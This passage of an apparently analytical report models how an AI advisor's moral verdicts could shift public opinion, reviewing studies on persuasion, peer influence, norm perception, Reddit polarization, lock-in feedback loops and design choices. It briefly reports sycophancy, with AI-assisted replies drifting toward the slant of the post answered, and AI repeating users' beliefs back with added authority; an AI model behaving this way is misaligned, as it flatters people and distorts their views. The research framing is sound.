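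A loss of trust might not change behaviour either, because how people rate an advisor is a poor guide to its influence. Participants in the first study by Landes and colleagues rated a human philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT but followed both equally. In *DeliberationBench*, people rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and compelling than most of the other models, yet it changed their opinions about as much. Teng and colleagues found that participants rated the persuasive and neutral conversations as equally convincing, and took this as a sign that participants had not noticed the persuasion.

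### A range for the advisor weight

The ranges below combine these results with some judgement. For policy questions, a shift of 12.9 points implies an α of about 0.25 if people start near the middle, but that chatbot was trying to persuade, so α should be lower for an ordinary advisor. The range for settled convictions is closer to a guess. The moral studies followed people for only two weeks, so the last column assumes that 14% of any shift lasts, as it did for British policies.

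| Type of question | α within minutes | α after several months |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar dilemma, such as the trolley problem | 0.13 to 0.6 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Everyday dilemma | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Policy question | Up to 0.25 | Up to 0.04 |
| Settled conviction, such as abortion | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.01 |

The earlier examples mostly used an α of 0.1, which is reasonable for an everyday dilemma on the day someone asks. Months later, if they have not asked again, that value is about seven times too high. The 4-point shift in public opinion from an advisor that says "right" 70% of the time would shrink to about 0.6 points, even if everyone had asked.

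A randomized trial could narrow these ranges. One group would get no advice, a second would always hear "right", a third would always hear "wrong", and a fourth would get a random verdict each time. Participants would return to the same questions every week or two for a couple of months, and researchers would measure their opinions again six months after the last conversation. The questions should cover both unfamiliar dilemmas and long-held convictions, and participants should answer on a slider so that small shifts do not look like reversals.

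If opinions have a standard deviation of 0.3, such a trial would need about 85 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between "right" and "wrong" when α is 0.13. It would need about 3,500 in each group for the same chance of detecting an α of 0.02 after several months. A fifth group that saw both verdicts side by side would show how much weight people give an advisor once they know it contradicts itself.

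## Whether a changed opinion spreads to other people

Someone who adopts an advisor's verdict may repeat it to a partner, argue for it at work or act on it where others can see. The peer weight, β, determines how much this influence on others adds to the advisor's direct effect. In the working model, a β of 0.5 doubles the shift in average opinion, while a β of 0.1 increases it by about a ninth.

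β is hard to measure because friends resemble each other anyway. They read the same news and live in similar circumstances, so two friends who both approve of assisted dying may never have influenced each other. The best evidence comes from studies in which the people who got a message were chosen at random, or in which one source reached many people at a known time.

### Votes among friends

The largest of these studies took place on Facebook on November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) showed about 60 million adult users a message that encouraged them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed it. About 611,000 users saw the same message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message. The researchers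 then looked up 6.3 million users in public voting records.

People who saw the message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The message without faces had no measurable effect. Each close friend who received the message with faces also raised a person's chance of voting by 0.22 percentage points. The average user had about ten close friends, defined as the people they interacted with most on the site. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through close friends.

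Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election with 15 million users matched to voting records. Being assigned to receive the message raised a person's turnout by 0.24 percentage points, and each close friend assigned to receive it raised that person's turnout by about 0.10 points. Under a stricter definition of close friend, which gave people about five each, roughly two friends voted because of the message for every person it mobilized directly.

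If votes spread as opinions do in the working model, β is the share of the total effect that came through other people, which was 0.82 in 2010 and 0.67 in 2012. Both figures are probably far too high for moral opinions. The 2010 effect of close friends was only slightly larger than chance could easily have produced. The calculation also assumes that the message affected friends only by changing whether its recipient voted. But someone who was going to vote anyway could press the button and remind their friends, which would add to the indirect effect but not the direct one. Most people also already approve of voting, so a friend who reminds them to vote doesn't have to overcome an opposing conviction.

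Close friends made up only 7% of Facebook friendships but accounted for all the detectable spread of voting, so a verdict that someone mentions to a few close friends could matter more than one they post to hundreds of acquaintances.

### Private opinions and perceived norms

In the working model, people respond to their peers' actual opinions, but real people can respond only to what they believe those opinions are. A *private opinion* is a person's own view of what is right, while a *perceived norm* is their impression of what others do or approve of. The two can differ widely. For example, most guests at a party may dislike the heavy drinking but join in because each thinks the others enjoy it.

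A single event can change the perceived norm without changing private opinions. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed the same 1,063 people five times around the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling that same-sex couples could marry. Just after the ruling, people gave higher estimates of public support for same-sex marriage and were more likely to expect that support to keep growing, but their own attitudes did not measurably change. According to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), the shift in perceived norms occurred regardless of people's politics and was still present weeks later.

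Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck ran an experiment with 1,673 people. Some read that experts expected the court to rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others read the opposite. The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* reports that personal attitudes in this experiment became more favourable along with the perceived norm. According to Tankard, opinions stayed stable after the real ruling because they are tied to people's other views, such as their religion.

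Paluck had found a similar pattern in Rwanda ten years after the 1994 genocide. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), one group listened for a year to a radio soap opera about two communities in conflict, in which a young couple from opposite sides start a coalition for peace. A control group listened to one about health. The drama changed listeners' behaviour and their perceptions of norms on subjects such as intermarriage, trust and open dissent, but did little to change their personal beliefs. Rwandans usually listen to the radio in groups, and discussion seemed to contribute to the drama's effects, although the experiment did not vary discussion separately.

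People may infer the norm more from one another's reactions than from the institution itself. Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, studied the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion in the United States. After the ruling, people's estimates of the share of Americans who supported legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points in a panel surveyed repeatedly and by 2.0 points in separate samples. The researchers attribute the rise to extensive coverage of opposition to the decision. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* (2022), members of the team suggest that public celebrations may have helped shift the perceived norm after the 2015 same-sex marriage ruling. When an AI advisor privately tells a million people that something is wrong,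 there are no public protests or celebrations from which they could infer the norm.

In principle, dividing the change in private opinion by the change in the perceived norm gives β, but the changes in the abortion study were too small for a useful estimate. Private support for legal access did not measurably change in the panel, which suggests a β near zero. It rose by 2.6 points in the separate samples, which suggests a β above 1, a value the model does not allow.

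Private attitudes sometimes follow a new norm. Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert used interviews with the same people before and after Iowa's supreme court legalized same-sex marriage, and concluded that the new norm had pressured some of them to change their attitudes. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes research in which anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that passed their own legislation. Attitudes may therefore need longer to change than the few weeks that Tankard and Paluck followed people after the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage.

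### Knowing what other people have heard

People who hear a public message also learn that others have heard it. Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters for norms because people often want to follow a rule only if others will too.

Suppose ten colleagues dislike their manager's cruel jokes, and each would object if they expected at least five others to back them up. If an advisor privately tells all ten that staying silent is wrong, they may all agree and still say nothing, because none of them knows what the others think. If someone reads out the same verdict at a meeting, each can see that everyone has heard it, and objecting becomes less risky. If the advisor privately tells five of them to speak up and five to keep quiet, even telling each other what it said will not give them enough support, because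 each person told to speak up will find only four others who were told the same.

Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, tested whether a message affects people differently when it is public than when it is private. The study took place in a village of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico, and the message was a 57-minute soap opera in which a loving husband gradually becomes violent. The village loudspeaker broadcast it, but hills kept the sound from reaching some houses. Within the loudspeaker's reach, randomly chosen households were also invited to listen together at the town hall. Outside its reach, randomly chosen households got the soap opera on a CD, and staff hinted to them that they might be the only ones who had it. Over the next few days, Arias surveyed 340 people. The table compares each group with people who lived outside the loudspeaker's reach and got no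 CD.

| How people could hear the soap opera | Belief that the community sees violence against women as a serious problem | Signed a petition for a women's support group |
|---|---|---|
| Invited to the public meeting | +0.64 standard deviations | +18 points |
| Loudspeaker only | +0.40 standard deviations | +6 points (not significant) |
| Private CD | −0.13 standard deviations (not significant) | +2 points (not significant) |

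The script repeatedly described the village's own citizens as rejecting violence. People with the CD therefore heard the same claim about the norm as everyone else, but had no reason to think their neighbours had heard it. The public broadcast also made people more pessimistic about whether violence would decline.

The CD group had only 59 people, so the survey could have missed a modest private effect of the soap opera. Who lived within the loudspeaker's reach was not randomized, although the two areas were similar on the characteristics Arias checked. Villagers may also have changed only what they were willing to tell an interviewer. Even that would matter for a norm, because people learn their neighbours' views from what those neighbours are willing to say.

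Correcting people's beliefs one at a time can fail for a related reason. Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, argue that someone who privately learns that most people oppose a norm may still follow it if they think everyone else believes most people support it.

A consistent advisor could avoid this problem. By the earlier estimate, two people who send GPT-4.1 the same text get the same verdict about 97% of the time. If users knew this, and knew that many others had asked, each could infer from their own answer what nearly everyone else had heard. They could infer nothing about other people's answers if the advisor chose each person's verdict separately at random. Inconsistency therefore makes it harder for an advisor to establish a new norm, even if the advisor changes each person's private opinion just as much. At present,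 though, most users can only guess who else has asked a question.

### A few students who take a public stance

A small group can change the behaviour of a whole community if its members are visible. In *Changing climates of conflict* (2016), Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow mapped the social networks of 56 schools with 24,191 students. In randomly chosen schools, they encouraged a random group of 20 to 32 students to take a public stance against conflict. Over a year, these schools had 25% fewer disciplinary reports of student conflict than the others. (The original figure was 30%, which Paluck and colleagues later corrected.)

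The schools had about 430 students on average, so each group made up only 5% to 7% of its school. The effect was stronger when the group included more "social referents", students who attract a lot of attention from their peers. These students spread the perception that conflict was less socially acceptable, according to the abstract quoted in *An anti bullying program that works big time* (Blattman, 2016).

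All the students in these groups promoted the same message. An advisor that gave random verdicts would lead some people to promote each side, and their efforts would partly cancel. They would cancel less reliably where a few students had most of the influence, as in the earlier example of the ten commentators. A school's norm might then depend on which verdicts its most popular students happened to get.

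### Small differences that grow

The best evidence that social influence can amplify chance comes from an experiment on a music website, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to songs from a list of 48 by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

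All eight worlds started with the same songs, zero downloads and similar people, but different songs became hits. A song's market share varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently. Popular songs were also further ahead of unpopular ones in every world than in the independent group. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Quality still had some effect, since the songs that did best among independent listeners rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but the others could do well or badly.

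A simple model shows why a visible count has this effect. Suppose people answer a moral question one after another and can see what share of earlier people answered "right". Each person copies a random earlier answer with probability w, and otherwise answers "right" with probability p. After n people, the next person's answer shrinks the gap between the visible share and p by a fraction (1 − w)/(n + 1) on average. Between the hundredth person and the millionth, the gap therefore shrinks to about

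10,000^−(1 − w)

of its earlier size. Suppose p is 0.5 but, by luck, 60 of the first 100 people answer "right". If nobody copies (w = 0), that 10-point lead falls to 0.001 points by the millionth person. If people copy nine times in ten, 4 points of it remain. If they always copy, the expected lead never shrinks.

People who consult an advisor alone see no such count of how many others it has told "right", and its verdict to one person does not normally change its verdict to the next. They may hear what a few friends think, but different circles of friends will have received different verdicts, so the early verdicts do not push everyone in the same direction. The visitors to the music site also had no starting opinions about the songs and nothing at stake. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where people can talk to each other and the media cover hits.

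Random differences between verdicts could still grow in this way if people saw the verdicts given to others. A screenshot of one answer might spread to millions of people, or a company might display the most popular answers. Training a model on its users' reactions could also carry random differences in early verdicts into later ones.

### Words that spread from ChatGPT

There is good evidence that at least one habit, a preference for certain words, has passed from an AI system into human speech. For *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues had GPT models edit texts written by people and noted which words the models added most, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". They then looked for these words in podcasts. The latest version of the study covers 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation up to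 April 2026. The researchers estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by tracking other words that had followed a similar trend before its release but that ChatGPT does not favour.

By 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in science and technology podcasts about 44% more often than expected. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common. But in the last six months of the data, "delve" was 15% less common than expected. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid it once it became known as an AI word. OpenAI's later models also used it less.

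In an experiment with 496 people, participants quickly picked up words from a chatbot. They played a picture-guessing game with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

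The spread of ChatGPT's vocabulary is weak evidence that moral views spread in the same way. Saying "delve" instead of "explore" doesn't conflict with the speaker's beliefs, and few listeners would object, but someone who changes their mind about euthanasia may have to give up other beliefs and argue with their family. ChatGPT also favoured the same words in all its conversations, so its influence on vocabulary added up, whereas inconsistent verdicts push people in different directions.

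The podcast data also provide little evidence about β. Many hosts use ChatGPT themselves, and the data do not show whether a host learned a word from it or from another person. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a source with many connections changed word use even among people who had no contact with it, but that result comes from the model's assumptions about copying.

### A range for the peer weight

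None of these studies measured how far one person's moral opinion moves when a friend's opinion changes, so the ranges below are rough judgements. The Facebook experiments suggest an upper limit, which should be well below their figures of 0.67 to 0.82. The surveys around the Supreme Court rulings suggest settled opinions barely respond within a few weeks.

| Type of question | β for private opinions |
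|---|---|
| Something people keep to themselves, such as a partner's affair | About 0 |
| Settled conviction, such as abortion | 0 to 0.2 |
| Unsettled question that friends discuss | 0.2 to 0.5 |

Most of the earlier examples used a β of 0.5, the top of this range. At a β of 0.2, the 4-point shift from an advisor that says "right" 70% of the time would be only 2.5 points. People's public words and actions may respond more strongly than their private opinions, as they did in Rwanda.

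A randomized trial could measure β directly by surveying the friends of people who get advice. If the trial advised only one person in each circle of friends, the effect on the others would be tiny. Suppose α is 0.13, β is 0.3 and everyone has five equally trusted friends. Opposite verdicts would leave two advised people 13 points apart, and their friends would differ by a fifth of 30% of that, or about 0.8 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require surveying about 23,000 friends for each verdict.

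A better trial would advise all five of a person's friends but not the person. If the advisor tells all five "right" in one group and "wrong" in the other, the unadvised people in the two groups should end up about 4 points apart. The trial would then need about 930 unadvised people in each group, or about 330 if it also recorded their opinions beforehand and these predicted their later opinions well (a correlation of 0.8). The researchers would not tell them which question their friends had discussed with the advisor. A month later, they would ask them what they thought about it and what they believed their friends thought.

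In a third group, each of the five friends would get a separate random verdict, as they might from an inconsistent advisor. In a fourth, all five would hear the same verdict together, so each would know the others had heard it. Comparing the fourth group with the friends who heard the same verdict separately would show how much that knowledge adds to the verdict's effect.

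## What has been measured in public discourse since 2022

A few studies have searched millions of online comments and chatbot conversations for changes in public discussion since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Experiments on individuals cannot show whether such changes have occurred. The studies measured what people wrote, which may differ from what they believe, and little of it concerned private moral questions.

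### Political comments on Reddit

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) studies a sample of 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit.

They scored each comment's political slant by its vocabulary. Phrases that Democrats used more often in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence", moved the score towards −1, and phrases that Republicans used more often, such as "illegal immigrants", moved it towards +1. They classified each commenter as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by the average score of that person's comments between June 1 and December 1, 2021.

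Wang and colleagues used difference-in-differences to separate ChatGPT's effect from seasonal patterns. They compared each author's comments from the three months before November 30, 2022 with those from the three months after, then subtracted the corresponding change a year earlier.

By this measure, liberal-leaning commenters' comments became more liberal by 0.0030, and conservative-leaning commenters' comments became more conservative by 0.0026. Comments from people with no clear leaning barely changed. Both shifts are less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but Wang and colleagues point out that they would move a typical comment from the middle of its side's range into the most extreme 30%. Such small shifts can have this effect because most comments score at or near zero.

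Wang and colleagues also repeated the analysis with three false release dates. Both groups moved towards the centre when the date was one year or six months too early. There was little change when the date was that of the midterm elections, November 8, 2022. They concluded that neither an existing trend nor the elections explained the polarization.

Wang and colleagues trace this result to replies. They scored comments with a program that estimates whether a human wrote a text, and labelled the lowest-scoring 30% as AI-assisted. The AI-assisted replies moved away from their writers' usual slant and towards the slant of whatever they were answering. As a result, replies to the writer's own side became more partisan, and replies to the other side became milder by a smaller amount. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of sycophancy. It differs from the mirroring in the working model because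 the text follows the person being answered, not the person who asked the AI for help.

The labels are doubtful because the program gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being human, although nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT's release. The slant score also counts phrases regardless of what the commenter says about them. A liberal who attacks "voter ID laws" in a reply to a post about them has still used a Republican phrase. A long reply that repeats a post's wording can therefore appear to share the post's politics.

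### A problem with the comparison year

The apparent polarization may come from how the study sorted its authors. The table separates the two changes that the method subtracts from each other. A minus sign means a liberal shift, and "less active" authors are the 90% who commented least.

| Authors | Change after November 30, 2021 | Change after November 30, 2022 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
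| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Less active liberal-leaning | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
| Less active conservative-leaning | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

The two groups barely moved after ChatGPT's release. Wang and colleagues found a difference because both groups had moved towards the centre a year earlier. They acknowledge that they found a change from the previous year's pattern and did not find that the groups had moved apart in absolute terms.

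The earlier move towards the centre is what we would expect from *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose someone with no particular leaning writes ten comments in autumn 2021 and happens to use a Republican phrase in one, so the study classes them as conservative-leaning. Their comments that winter probably contain no such phrase, so the person seems to have moved to the centre. This effect had worn off long before autumn 2022, so there was no similar move after ChatGPT's release.

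Several details fit this explanation. The sorting period ended on December 1, 2021, almost exactly when the "after" period began in the comparison year. The effect was largest among less active authors, whose averages depend more on chance because they rest on few comments. The pattern also reversed in the test that used a date six months too early. When the sorting period began in June 2021, liberal-leaning authors seemed to become more liberal by 0.0033 and conservative-leaning authors more conservative by 0.0018.

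Wang and colleagues attribute the larger effect among less active authors to heavier use of ChatGPT, since these authors' comments became longer relative to the year before. But that comparison has the same problem. Less active liberal-leaning authors' comments became slightly shorter after November 2022, though they shrank by much less than in the previous year. Sorting the authors by comments they wrote before June 2021, outside both periods, would be a fairer test.

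The fall in hostility does not depend on how the commenters were sorted. Wang and colleagues measured hostility by how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate". It fell by about 0.004 on both sides, or 3% to 4% of a standard deviation, after hardly changing the year before. It also fell among comments that the program classed as human-written, which may mean that people adapted to a more polite forum. But the midterm elections took place three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and people may have become less hostile once they were over. The tests with false dates covered slant but did not check for this fall in hostility.

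Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even a real shift in the comments would not show that opinions had changed. One comment in their sample begins "Here's ChatGPT's take on what Republicans should be thinking", which does not show what the person who posted it thinks. A forum full of such comments could still change what readers perceive as the norm.

### A feedback loop between users and AI

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for the opposite effect, a loss of variety. They suggest that AI models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs again. Eventually a population could become *locked in* to a false belief, holding it so firmly that new evidence hardly matters.

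In their mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps getting their own new evidence, which contains random errors, and also hears an AI's summary of what everyone believes. People treat the summary as independent evidence, but it already includes their own earlier beliefs. The AI makes the same mistake about what people tell it, so both count the same evidence repeatedly.

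Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. With N − 1 people and one AI, each trip around the loop multiplies the confidence already in the system by

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂.

If this number is below 1, old confidence fades and new evidence leads everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, old confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh later evidence. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group then has no chance of settling on the true value. For example, 100 people with both weights at 0.09 learn the truth, because 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, but with both weights at 0.11 the product is 1.21 and the group settles on a wrong value.

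A popular advisor won't necessarily cause lock-in, even though the formula includes the number of people. Qiu and colleagues note that people and AI systems may give each individual's belief less weight as the group grows, and that fact-checking and knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere work against the loop. The model also leaves out lasting attachment to starting opinions and, like Golub and Jackson's, assumes that there is a true value to find.

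They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who read all their opinions and announced a summary. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the simulated people converged on a position near one end of the scale. In the example about the late US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two clusters with an average near 0.5 and ended close together at around 0.9.

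This shows that the loop can work in a group of language models, but the models were told how much to trust the expert and never saw outside evidence. They were also copies of one model, which probably made agreement easier.

### Changes in what users write about

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They analyzed about 838,000 conversations by 167,000 people over a year. They used language models to help extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arrange them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

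They measured diversity by picking two concepts at random from users' messages and finding the smallest branch that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number on that branch, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T.

Diversity is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. At 0.5, users' messages would be as alike as if every pair of concepts came from a branch containing about 2,300 of the 5.4 million concepts.

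Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people learning to use the models in more varied ways could explain the increases. They also suggest that users may have divided their tasks between the two models, but doubt that this explains the large difference in value-related concepts.

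The stronger evidence for a loop comes from the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on such a date suggests that the new version caused it. The trend in diversity bent downward at all three switches the study could examine. This held across most measures for two of the switches but was less consistent for the third, to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

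They also followed the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between individuals and for change over time. All six measures pointed to less diversity after new versions, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and are not certain why diversity dropped. A new version may attract different uses, or it may handle some requests so well that people make more of them.

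The measure also reflects people's topics more than their positions. If two users who had been asking about euthanasia and tax both started asking only about euthanasia, measured diversity would fall even if they disagreed completely about it.

### What people tell chatbots about politics

People rarely express political opinions to chatbots. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, one of them a later, larger version of WildChat. Two language models classified the users' messages, and the labels used in the main analysis matched human judgments 85% of the time on whether a message was political.

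Politics came up in 3.9% of conversations, under a broad definition that included questions about government forms and benefits. People asked for information or explanations in about 65% of the political messages, and for help with writing or documents in 25%. They expressed an opinion or argued for one in only 9%.

In WildChat, 3.3% of conversations were political, and users took a position in 8.2% of those, or about one conversation in 370 overall. Among conversations shared publicly through a link, users took a position in 27.8% of the political ones. Studies of shared conversations will therefore overstate how often people use chatbots for political argument.

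This limits how often an advisor can mirror a political opinion that the user has stated, though the advisor may still guess one from other clues. It is weaker evidence about moral advice, because a question about a brother's unpaid debt would not count as political, and the person asking may make their own view obvious.

Zu also found that a public event can quickly change what people write to chatbots. After the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the US presidential election on November 6, 2024, the share of Americans' political conversations in which they took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. Neither share changed measurably outside the United States. Americans also took positions more often in political conversations that were not about the election.

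The election result probably made people more willing to express political convictions they already had, since it could hardly have given so many people new ones overnight. A sudden change in users' messages is therefore weak evidence of a change in opinion, whether it follows an election or a new version of GPT. Zu did not analyse the chatbots' replies, and states that the study cannot show whether they persuaded anyone.

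### Similarity of ideas in creative work

The evidence that AI makes people's work more alike is strongest for creative tasks, because many of the studies are experiments that compare people working with and without AI. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but reliable increase in similarity. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece would be more typical than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time.

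An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger loss of diversity (0.86 standard deviations), but from only six experiments. The effect may also depend on how people use AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) modified an earlier story-writing experiment so that the ideas came from AI systems playing varied characters. The stories did not become significantly more alike, but there were only 97 of them, compared with 293 in the original, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

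*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the increase in similarity in de Rooij and Biskjaer's review was largest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was smaller for open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Some studies also found that people's ideas remained more alike in later tasks without AI, but few tested this.

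A moral dilemma, like the transport problem, has a limited range of plausible answers. But people can borrow a plot or a slogan, or pick up the word "delve", without giving up a belief. Measures of text similarity can also miss opposite verdicts, the difference that matters most in moral advice. For example, "You should forgive him" and "You should not forgive him" are nearly identical as text.

### How distance and similarity can grow together

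The table sets the studies of public writing beside the review of creative work.

| Study | What it measured | Main finding | Main doubt about moral opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Partisan phrases and hostility in Reddit comments | Partisan groups moved apart relative to the year before; hostility fell | Sorting may have produced the movement apart |
| Qiu and colleagues | Variety of concepts in messages to ChatGPT | Trends turned downward after new versions, with some increases over the year | Subjects are not opinions |
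| Zu | Political content of messages to chatbots | Few stated opinions, but more after an election result | No measure of persuasion |
| de Rooij and Biskjaer | Similarity of ideas, designs and texts | Small increase with AI | Creative work, not convictions |

If the sorting of authors explains the Reddit result, there is no conflict. Even if it doesn't, opinions can move further apart while messages become less diverse. For example, a public that used to argue mildly about ten subjects might come to argue fiercely about two.

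Two camps can also move further apart on a single question while opinion as a whole becomes less spread out. If the camps are equal in size, the total variance is the variance within each camp plus the square of half the distance between their averages. Suppose the averages are 0.35 and 0.65 and the standard deviation within each camp is 0.2. The total variance is 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625. If the averages move to 0.3 and 0.7 and the standard deviation within each camp falls to 0.1, the total variance falls to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. An advisor that gave each camp its own standard answer could have this effect.

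In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that AI makes the wording of texts more varied but their ideas more alike. They tested this with personal statements by 372,793 college applicants.

### Data that could separate the views

None of these studies follows the moral opinions of heavy and light users of AI assistants over time, so none isolates the effect of using one. Simply comparing the two groups would not isolate it either. If heavy users were more accepting of assisted dying, they might have been so before they used an assistant, perhaps because they were younger or less religious. Hewitt and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomly assigned control group, but each participant had only one conversation.

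Researchers running a long-term survey could randomly offer some participants a free subscription to an assistant and ask everyone about the same moral issues every few months. If random verdicts cancel out, the average opinion and the gap between parties should stay about the same in both groups. If an advisor makes people more alike, the spread of opinion should fall among those with the subscription, and if it divides them, the gap between parties should grow. To test whether varied verdicts preserve disagreement, the researchers would also need to compare an assistant that varies its verdicts with one that does not.

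Such a survey would have to be very large. Suppose the advisor weight is 0.02 after several months, which is within the earlier range for everyday dilemmas. If every subscriber and nobody else asked about the same question, the spread of opinion would be about 4% lower among subscribers. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take roughly 20,000 people in each group. If only one subscriber in ten asked, it would take about two million. Comparing each person's answers before and after would reduce these numbers, but ordinary opinion polls could easily miss an effect of this size.

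Studying only people who have asked the question would be more efficient. Zu recommends linking conversations to surveys and to histories that users agree to share. If a software update reversed the advisor's usual verdict on a question, researchers could then compare people who asked in the week before the update with people who asked in the week after. The two groups should be much alike apart from the verdict they heard. At an advisor weight of 0.02, their opinions would differ by about 2 points out of 100 several months later. By the earlier calculation, detecting that difference would take about 3,500 people in each group.

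## Which design choices change the outcome

Developers have to decide how their assistants answer moral questions long before anyone could finish studies of that size. In the working model, those decisions determine whether average opinion moves by 10 points or not at all.

### Seven designs compared

The table uses an advisor weight (α) of 0.1 and a peer weight (β) of 0.5. Half the public starts at 0.25 and half at 0.75, and people talk only within their own group. Without an advisor, both groups would keep their starting opinions and the average would stay at 0.5.

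| Design | Average opinion | Where the groups end up | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed verdict of "right" for everyone | 0.60 | 0.40 and 0.80 | −36% |
| Separate draws, "right" 70% of the time | 0.54 | 0.34 and 0.74 | −33% |
| Separate draws matched to public opinion (50%) | 0.50 | 0.30 and 0.70 | −32% |
| One fair draw shared by everyone in each round | Fluctuates around 0.50, typically by 5.8 points | Fluctuate together around 0.30 and 0.70 | −36% |
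| A balanced answer of 0.5 for everyone | 0.50 | 0.30 and 0.70 | −36% |
| Graded answers that match each asker's opinion (κ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.75 | None |
| Yes-or-no verdicts that always take the asker's side | 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.80 | +44% |

In the first five designs, the advisor's answer does not depend on what the asker already thinks. So each group's final average is 80% of its starting opinion plus 20% of the advisor's average answer, and the gap between the groups always shrinks by a fifth. These designs differ in how they change the average and how much random scatter they add.

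A fixed verdict moves the average to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, the furthest any design could move it with these weights.

How firmly an advisor commits to a verdict matters as well as how consistent it is. An advisor that answers each person separately, and says "right" 70% of the time, moves public opinion by 4 points. An advisor that gave everyone the same qualified answer, scored at 0.7, would also move it by 4 points, but people wouldn't get conflicting verdicts. If a developer trained the second advisor to stop hedging and simply say "right", the shift would grow to 10 points, although the advisor would still be on the same side.

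Matching the draws to public opinion as a whole protects the average but still pulls both groups towards the middle.

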